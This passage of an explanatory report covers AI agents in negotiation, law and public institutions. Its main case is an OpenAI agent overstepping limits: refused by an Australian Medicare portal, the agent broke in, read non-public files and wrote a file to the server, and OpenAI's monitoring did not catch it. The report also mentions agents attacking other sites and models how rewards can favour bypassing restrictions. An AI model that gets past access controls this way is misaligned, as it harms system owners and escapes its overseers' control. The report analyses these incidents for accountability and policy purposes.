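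Pactum's own claims are bolder. It told Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. Pactum's *Capture savings* states that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign to negotiate payment terms preferred the software to a human negotiator. The company's customer page says it now has more than 50 large customers. Pactum has an interest in reporting good figures, and suppliers may hesitate to criticise a tool that their biggest customer has chosen.

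The pilot's results are more modest and more believable, but they too seem to come from the companies involved. The pilot apparently had no comparison group, so the same suppliers might have accepted a standard letter offering the same terms. It also took place before ChatGPT came out, and its chatbot negotiated with people, so it is weak evidence about how today's agents bargain with each other.

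The figures don't include what the suppliers gained or lost. A lower price only moves money from the supplier to Walmart, and later payment can cost the supplier more than it saves Walmart. Suppose a supplier waits 20 more days for $10,000 and has to borrow that amount at 12% a year. It pays about $66 in interest, while Walmart, if it can borrow at 4%, saves about $22. The supplier would need something in return, such as a larger order, for the deal to benefit both.

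Companies that use AI agents to negotiate often keep a person in charge of the outcome. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, according to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. This approval should catch a price above the limit. An expert who knows the market might also recognise a legal but poor price, which most consumers could not do.

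### Is a weak agent better than none?

The best argument for negotiating agents is that bargaining takes time and many people are bad at it. In Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum argues that companies never negotiate with most of their suppliers because they lack the staff. This is a sales pitch, but the reasoning is sound, since cheaper bargaining makes small savings worth pursuing, just as cheaper drafting makes small legal claims worth filing. Tenants and job applicants also tend to have less practice at negotiating than landlords and employers.

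Even a weak agent can help someone who would otherwise accept the asking price. Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 to both Ben and his neighbour, and the dealer asks 95. Ben hates haggling, so on his own he would pay 95 and gain 5. With a weak agent that gets the price down to 88, he gains 12. His neighbour's better agent might get it for 75, a gain of 25. Ben gains less than his neighbour but more than he would have without an agent. None of the four experiments measured this benefit, because none compared people's results through an agent with what they would have achieved alone. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. This shows that they enjoyed it or valued the saved effort, but not that they got better prices.

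The argument is strongest where people already haggle, as over cars, rents and salaries. It is much weaker in shops with fixed prices, where a poor negotiator pays the same as a good one. If agents made every price negotiable, sellers could raise the asking price to 105 and let the agents bargain it down. The neighbour would still pay 75, Ben, with his weak agent, might pay 97, and a customer without an agent would have to pay 105 or leave without buying. Large merchants could also afford better models than most of their customers, as Zhu and colleagues warn. Competition between sellers would limit these price increases, unless the sellers' agents learned to avoid competing, as the trading programs did.

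Unskilled negotiators could get some of the benefit without giving up the decision. Rai and Rana, writing for News Arena India, favour AI that coaches people and gives them feedback over AI that replaces them. Smith reports in *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* that Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, doubts that people are ready to delegate decisions to shopping agents and suggests using the agents to search for information. Ben could ask an agent what similar bicycles have sold for, learn that 99 is a bad price, and then do the haggling himself.

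## The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the files of an Australian government website. Services Australia, which runs the site and also ran Robodebt, had not invited the agent and did not find out for almost three months.

### A question about skin medicines

According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, and failed. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According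 to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began with routine requests and broke in after the portal rejected some of them.

In an email to the agency, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent also retrieved statistics, some of them not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Australian officials said that the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. This is a better reason for confidence about patient records, because it does not depend on OpenAI having read its own records correctly.

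OpenAI's accounts differ on whether the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had. Officials later assured their minister that there was no evidence of this. Less than three weeks after the email, according to Anews, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the things the model had accessed.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said at first that the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". By early October, Information Age was reporting that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, and that some of the data was not public.

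### From the breach to the Prime Minister

At a senator's request, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident on 23 November. Information Age used them to compile a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, so some reports give the earlier date.

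| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, rate the incident "low" in impact, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and close the portal | 88 |
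| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office tells the Prime Minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach, and 83 of them passed before OpenAI sent its email. A faster response from the agency could have closed it at most five days sooner.

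### What each party missed

The agent bypassed a restriction to answer a question that did not justify doing so. OpenAI also made this possible by giving internet access to an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The company has since tightened its network restrictions.

OpenAI's monitoring failed next. The company had kept records of what its agents did, but it found the breach only in a retrospective review begun after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted against their users' intentions. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for more. A check during the run could have been much simpler than this search,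 because an agent looking up health spending has no reason to create files on a government server.

Services Australia did not detect the intrusion. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, and he described it as "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that the portal's defences were weak. The agency had logs, which its staff went through in September to check OpenAI's account, but apparently nothing in them had set off an alarm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised investigators would look into this, but the government has not published their findings.

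OpenAI sent its notice to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff checked it once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already exploited a flaw, which it presented as a "security vulnerability". The inbox would have been the right place for an independent researcher to report having spotted one. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, so the company had contacts in the government.

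The agency then passed the news upwards slowly. Its "low" rating was reasonable for the data alone, but did not reflect what was unusual about the incident. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, planned to raise it with the minister's office at a "regular catchup". According to the written briefing for the minister, the breach had no regulatory implications, yet less than two months later the government cited it when announcing a new regulator. On 19 September an official in Gallagher's office asked whether the agency had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute. McDonald replied that it had not, because it had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. Services Australia needed a rule that any break-in by an autonomous agent is reported to the national cybersecurity bodies at once, however little the agent took, because the same agent may be trying other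 agencies, as this one had already tried the Institute of Health and Welfare.

The documents also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government did. McDonald intended to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The portal had already been offline for three days, so silence was probably no longer needed to keep attackers from exploiting the weakness.

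### A legitimate task does not authorise every means

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which states that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The company says it did not intend this, which is believable because it had nothing to gain from a portal of Medicare totals. But the agent was still pursuing the task OpenAI had given it.

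The agent would have needed two permissions to complete the task. OpenAI could authorise it to do research, but only Services Australia could let anyone read the portal's non-public files, so even an explicit order from OpenAI to fetch them would not have been enough. A technical weakness that exposes files does not amount to consent to read them.

A careful human researcher would reload a page that failed to load and look for another public source if a table lacked the figure. A login screen or a message denying access means that the owner has restricted access, so she would ask for permission or report that she could not get the figure. An agent that treats all of these obstacles as technical problems will keep trying to get past them.

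Training can encourage this. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for the correct figure and nothing for any other answer. An honest report that the figure is not public then scores zero, the same as giving up. If going around a restriction produces the figure with probability p, and the developer deducts c points whenever it detects this, which happens with probability d, then:

- average score for going around the restriction = p − d × c

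If p is 0.3, the penalty must exceed 3 points for stopping to score better when the developer catches one violation in ten, but only a third of a point when it catches nine in ten. Better monitoring would therefore change what the model learns as well as help the developer respond sooner. The developer could also reward honest reports of failure, but if each earned half a point, the model would score better by abandoning any permitted search with less than an even chance of success. This is a plausible explanation of the agent's behaviour, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

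It is also unclear how plainly the portal refused. Albanese said its blocks "clearly" meant no, and the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Marles compared its conduct to scaling a fence. Anews reports a milder account from OpenAI, in which the model ran into difficulties before it took unauthorised actions. The technical findings would settle this. Websites sometimes deny access by mistake or to slow down automated traffic, so an agent that stops at every such message will fail at some legitimate tasks. Failing to look up spending on skin medicine would do little harm, since the researcher can write to the agency and ask.

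### How soon to tell the victim

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed its notice to learn more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to inform those affected even with partial information. The changing account of the credentials supports this view, because the first notice was still incomplete after an extra month of investigation. An early warning followed by corrections would have served Services Australia better.

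OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged that they currently choose whether to report breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report one within days. But relying on companies to volunteer incidents is risky. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until after Reuters had broken the story. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

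A legal deadline for reporting incidents would help, but how much depends on when the reporting period starts. If companies had three days from discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. A company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report, so reporting rules need to come with a duty to monitor.

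The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. A single government contact point, staffed around the clock, would have avoided the day and a half that the report sat in the inbox, and probably the weekend delay that followed.

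### What Australia plans to do

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government released the recommendations but not the findings. It quotes the recommendation on notification, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further and promised mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty and sets no start date.

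The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can fine AI companies. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) lists six planned obligations for developers of advanced models:

- protect the models during development and operation
- identify serious risks and manage them
- allow independent safety and security evaluations
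- notify the authorities quickly of incidents
- publish their safety and governance frameworks
- comply with standards as these change

The government has not said how large the fines will be. Companies that report incidents in time may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest that the site compiled partly with AI. This protection would encourage disclosure, but it should not cover the failure to prevent the incident, because a company could then escape the consequences of poor safeguards by reporting promptly.

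It is still not settled whether anyone committed an offence in June. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, while Arab 48, drawing on the Associated Press, says this is unclear. In September, government sources thought an offence was unlikely. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of a prosecution is little evidence of whether the law was broken.

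Prosecution is difficult partly because hacking offences usually require a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said a company should never be able to argue that it "did not know the computer was loaded". The review proposed that officials consider an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, which makes a company liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would have to examine OpenAI's precautions instead of looking for an employee who intended the unauthorised access. But the proposal is aimed at egregious cases, and a single break-in that exposed aggregate statistics might not qualify.

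OpenAI has promised technical support for the affected agencies and a task force with independent Australian experts to recommend better ways to notify governments. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI will also offer credits for cyber defence. These offers may be useful, but OpenAI also has commercial reasons to make them because it wants to build data centres in Australia.

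### Defences for institutions that use no agents

Services Australia could not have prevented the breach by choosing a safer agent or giving it narrower permissions, because the agent was not its own. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to monitor their agents live, log what they do and be able to halt them. It presents these controls as the responsibility of whoever runs the agent, which in this case was OpenAI. An institution whose systems are accessed by another organisation's agent cannot check whether that organisation has applied them.

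Obscure websites used to have some protection because they held little of interest to criminals, who have little reason to spend a week breaking into a collection of health statistics when a bank or a hospital offers more. But a research agent looks for whatever might answer its question, and it may put as much effort into a worthless target as into a valuable one. The portal was an old system that probably interested few people beyond researchers, but this did not protect it once an agent was looking for a figure that it might contain.

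Deliberate attackers can use the same weaknesses. In October the ASD reported that it had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than before, and that hackers were using AI to find flaws faster (The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026)). Burke said that vulnerabilities were now exploited about 10 hours after being detected, down from about two and a half years. If he is even roughly right, checking an inbox once a day is too slow.

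Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is awkward coming from OpenAI, whose own agent broke in, because the victims would bear part of the cost. But they would need the protection even if OpenAI never made another mistake, because other operators will make mistakes and some will attack on purpose.

The review recommended shutting down systems that do not need to be online, or separating them from other systems. Gallagher has asked for the portal's data to be moved to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected site for open data. If the agency publishes the statistics there as plain files, researchers and their agents can download them without sending queries to an ageing program. The agency would still have to keep unpublished figures off any server the public can reach.

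## Who answers for what an agent does

OpenAI admitted that its agent had entered the Australian portal, but that did not settle whether anyone had broken the law. Civil courts have begun to face similar questions in disputes over refunds, job applications and online shopping. In the three cases below, the judges treated software as something that people and companies use, so they had to decide which person or company was responsible for what it did.

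### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control, as a lawyer or an estate agent does. The agent owes the principal loyalty, care and obedience to lawful instructions, and the principal can sue if the agent breaches these duties. An agent that claims authority it does not have may also have to compensate people who relied on the claim.

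An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe these duties or pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the common law that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. When Mona signed emails with an employee's name, the Stockholm licensing office could have complained about Andon Labs but had no claim against Mona. However, the company that supplies an AI system can be a legal agent, a possibility that became central to the case against Workday.

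### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. Its chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

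Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule through the link, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain its reasoning for the second argument, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took it to mean, "in effect", that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and he saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

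Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, meaning it failed to take reasonable care to avoid misleading a customer who then relied on what it said. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. Unlike the American rulings discussed below, this was a final decision on the claim.

The legal scholar Steve Hedley cautioned that *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The lawyer Barry Sookman sees it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools (*Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, 2024). Rivers, who decided the case, had little to analyse because Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked.

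The ruling also depends on negligence, which could matter more as chatbots improve. Suppose another airline tests its chatbot on 10,000 questions about fares and corrects every mistake it finds, but the chatbot later gives a customer a new wrong answer. The airline could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and if a court agreed, the customer could lose a claim for negligent misrepresentation over the same false statement for which Moffatt received a refund.

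### Contracts that no person reviewed

Moffatt relied on a false statement, but agents can also commit people to contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or reviewed the terms, and a person can form one with a company's software. The intention that contract law normally requires comes from the people who programmed the software and put it to use.

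Section 10 lets individuals cancel some transactions they made by mistake. Ben, the bicycle buyer from the negotiation example, can cancel if he types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated system and the system gives him no chance to prevent or correct the error. He must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy whatever he received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. But this rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's software. If Ben sets a limit of 100 and his agent agrees to 110, he would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, under which it is usually harder to cancel.

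In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to perform that action. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known.

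Under these rules, Mona's three-year electricity contract would probably bind Andon Labs, because Vattenfall had no obvious reason to think the contract would surprise the lab. Ben would have a better argument if the seller's agent had tricked his agent into revealing the limit of 100 and then sold him the bicycle for 110. He would still have to show that he could not reasonably have expected his agent to overspend, which will become harder as people learn how often agents overspend. If the price were 99, the rule would not help him, because he had authorised that much.

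Courts may also struggle to find anyone's intention behind a price that a language model set. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that two parties' programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. That approach works when a programmer has written the pricing rule, but a user who tells an agent to "get a good price" may know nothing about the offer it makes.

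### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

US employment discrimination law mainly regulates employers, but the relevant statutes also count an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to sue Workday on this basis. Workday had argued that it only supplied software and that its customers controlled their own hiring. Mobley's complaint alleged that employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring task to Workday, and that its software recommended some applicants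 and rejected others. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, which only carries out an employer's own decisions.

Lin thought a narrower reading could leave nobody liable for some discrimination. Her example was a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not know about the discrimination, and the vendor would not count as an employer. She rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

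The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Suppose the software advances 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 150 of 1,000 older ones. The older group's success rate is then half the younger group's, well below the four-fifths ratio that US regulators use as a rough warning sign. Mobley cannot calculate this ratio from his own rejections. He needs records from Workday and its customers, and those companies may still offer a lawful explanation for the difference.

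In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since customers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Lin did not accept that the scale of the alleged discrimination justified withholding notice from the people affected. In July she ruled that the group included applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. She did not decide in any of these rulings whether the software discriminated.

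Other vendors' liability may also depend on how much of the decision their customers hand over to the software. A clause in Workday's contracts that leaves every hiring decision to the employer may do little to protect the company if its software rejects people before anyone at the employer sees them. Employers also remain answerable for their own hiring practices.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. If a user asks it to buy something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have shown Amazon when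 an AI agent was active and made the agent easy to block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, after indicating that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

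The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users can lawfully use online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Its opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that autofills a customer's address, and pointed out that its own servers never contacted Amazon's. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of those servers. Amazon also relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

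Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". Access means entering a computer system, and on the evidence before him, the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Facebook case had assumed access without discussing it. Smith also applied the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, and he worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary customers into accomplices.

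The court considered only who had entered the system. It did not decide whether that person needed Amazon's permission to use an agent, so it did not hold that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. Smith expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law.

Smith had good reason not to extend a criminal law to a new product. But his account of who acts is slightly unconvincing, because a customer who asks for a pair of socks does not choose the clicks the agent makes to buy them. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing on similar grounds. The association argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and left it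 unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026), arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

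At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the court had removed parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The appeal depended heavily on how data moved between the user's computer, Perplexity and Amazon, so a version of the Assistant that moves data differently could lead to a different result.

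Constantin reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September without waiting for a court. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told customers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see their passwords. A block is much quicker than a lawsuit, but it works only while the platform can recognise the agent.

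The reasoning in Perplexity's favour would probably not protect OpenAI for the break-in in Australia, even setting aside the difference in national law. Perplexity could point to a customer who had opened her own account, whereas OpenAI gave its agent the task itself, and no user with access to the Services Australia portal was involved.

### The responsibility gap

Judges can hold a company liable without settling whether anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for some acts of learning machines, nobody does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

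1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience after its makers have finished building it.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot predict or control everything it does.
4. They are not responsible for the acts that they could neither predict nor control.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
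6. For some harmful acts, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The most common reply is that the first premise is too demanding. An office that uses an agent on 100,000 claims, knowing that it mishandles about 0.2% of them, can predict that about 200 people will suffer, though not which ones. If it uses the agent anyway, it is responsible for that choice, for the powers it gave the agent and for the checks it left out. After Mona's first impersonation, Andon Labs knew that there might be a second, even though it could not have known which name Mona would use.

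The second premise also doesn't fully fit today's agents. Most of them run on a model that does not change during use, so a developer can test the same model thousands of times before release. Its behaviour still depends on the emails and web pages it reads, and nobody can test all of those in advance. The gap is therefore smaller than Matthias's argument suggests, but it remains.

An operator may test its agent thoroughly, limit its powers and watch it closely, and the agent may still do harm that no one had reason to expect. Blaming the operator would be unfair, but the law can still make the operator compensate the victim, just as it often makes employers pay for their employees' negligence even when the employers did nothing wrong. This seems reasonable for agents too, since the operator gains from using the agent and can buy insurance, while the affected person had no say.

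### The nearest human

When an automated system fails, people sometimes wrongly blame the nearest human, who had little control over what happened. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this person as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

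One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice, and they made serious mistakes. Elish argues that "pilot error" is an incomplete explanation because years of automation had also weakened the skills the pilots needed.

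The tax employee who receives an AI-written summary could end up in the same position, because the agency's records will show that a person made the decision. If she lacked the original documents, the time to read them or the authority to disagree with the agent, the managers who designed her job bear more of the responsibility.

The concept can also excuse people too easily. The patients allege that a Cigna doctor denied hundreds of claims in one batch without opening a file. The company may have pressured the doctor, but a licensed physician can refuse to sign. Users of shopping agents have a stronger excuse. If Amazon enforces its terms against its customers, a user could lose her account over steps that Perplexity's servers chose, even though the appeals court wanted to protect people like her from prosecution.

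### Human lines of responsibility

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) proposes that public bodies maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that involves AI, and make sure that people can verify the system's output. It also proposes that they introduce AI only where it doesn't harm the faithful execution of the law or the institution's long-term stability.

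The rules rest on an argument about punishment. Bureaucracies keep officials in line partly because officials don't want to lose their jobs, income or liberty. A developer can give software something like this aversion, but an operator or intruder can remove it just as easily. Floridi and Sanders suggested that artificial agents could be accountable in a weaker sense, with modification or deletion as the sanction. Schmitz and Bryson consider this mere maintenance and compare it to swatting a fly. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistakenly hold the software responsible.

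A line of accountability must also lead to the right person. Schmitz and Bryson require someone who has room to make choices and who would mind being punished, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone faces punishment without that room to choose. In the earlier example, the benefits agent discards a doctor's letter as a duplicate and then marks the claim incomplete. The caseworker on duty never saw the letter. The head of service decided that the agent could close files without review, so under the framework she should answer for the result. This is better than blaming the caseworker, and a public body could settle who is responsible in advance by naming the person who approves each of the agent's powers.

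The verification rule is harder to satisfy. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can always check an AI system by comparing its inputs with its outputs, even if they don't understand how it works. Their example is a system that highlights the disputed points in two documents. A reader can quickly see whether a highlighted point is in dispute, but to find out whether the system missed one, she has to read both documents herself. If she does this every time, the system saves her little work. Checking only a random sample would leave most individual mistakes uncorrected.

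Robodebt shows that assigning responsibility clearly in law is not enough. Australian law already treated a computer's decision as the departmental secretary's own, yet officials faced only fines and demotions, and only years later. Someone outside the department needed the power to demand an explanation early and stop the scheme. The framework relies on elected officials for this, but under Robodebt ministers contributed to the failure.

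The framework also covers only the AI an institution chooses to use, and its suppliers. It would not have helped the Stockholm police decide what to do about Mona, or given Services Australia any power over OpenAI. The three rules are still a sensible minimum for a public body's own agents, though Schmitz and Bryson argue for them from theory and did not test them in an agency.

### Four accountability gaps

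People harmed by an agent can fail to get an explanation or compensation for quite different reasons. Suppose Nora applies for a flat, and the letting company turns her down after an AI agent reports an eviction that never happened.

| Gap | Nora's problem | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiable actor | She cannot find out that an agent was involved, or who ran it | A duty to disclose the agent and its operator |
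| No provable cause | She knows about the report but cannot show that it cost her the flat | Access to records, and a presumption against a company that kept none |
| Several parties blaming one another | The letting company blames the screening service, which blames the developer of the model | One party that must pay first and can then recover the money from the others |
| No accessible remedy | A court would agree with her, but suing would cost more than she could win | A cheap tribunal or a collective action |

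Removing one obstacle to accountability may only reveal another. Services Australia could not have identified the operator before OpenAI's email, because it did not know about the break-in. The patients suing UnitedHealth know the company and the software involved, but they still have to prove that nH Predict influenced the denials. An audit trail would help them only if they could obtain it.

When several companies blame one another, making the one that used the system pay first is simple for the victim and resembles the default in the UNCITRAL model law. But a small letting company may be unable to inspect the screening service's model, and its contract may limit what it can recover from the service. Nora should therefore also be able to sue the screening service directly, as Mobley is suing Workday.

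Moffatt could take his claim to a cheap tribunal where he could represent himself. A 60% chance of winning C$650.88 was worth about C$390 on average, well above the tribunal's C$125 fee but far below what a lawyer would normally charge for a trial. If no such tribunal had existed, Air Canada would have been just as liable but would probably have kept the money.

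## Assurance measures for agents in institutions

Jake Moffatt got his money back only after taking Air Canada to a tribunal over its chatbot's mistake. Many people would have given up, so an institution that uses an agent has to look for mistakes before anyone complains. Assurance is evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system behaves within stated limits.

A hypothetical office decides 100,000 disability benefit claims a year, or 400 each working day. Each claim takes an official an hour, so the office employs 63 officials. It is considering an AI agent that would read each claim and its evidence, write to the claimant about anything missing, and draft a decision for an official to approve.

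### Deciding whether to use an agent

Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, advised agencies in June 2026 to first establish whether AI is the right solution to their problem, MeriTalk reports. If most of the delay in this office comes from missing doctors' letters, a clearer form might help more than an agent and would be far easier to check. The office also has to confirm that the law allows the method, which the Australian government failed to do before Robodebt.

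The office must then choose which mistakes it would rather make. Suppose it can set the agent to be more or less demanding about evidence, with these invented results per 100,000 claims:

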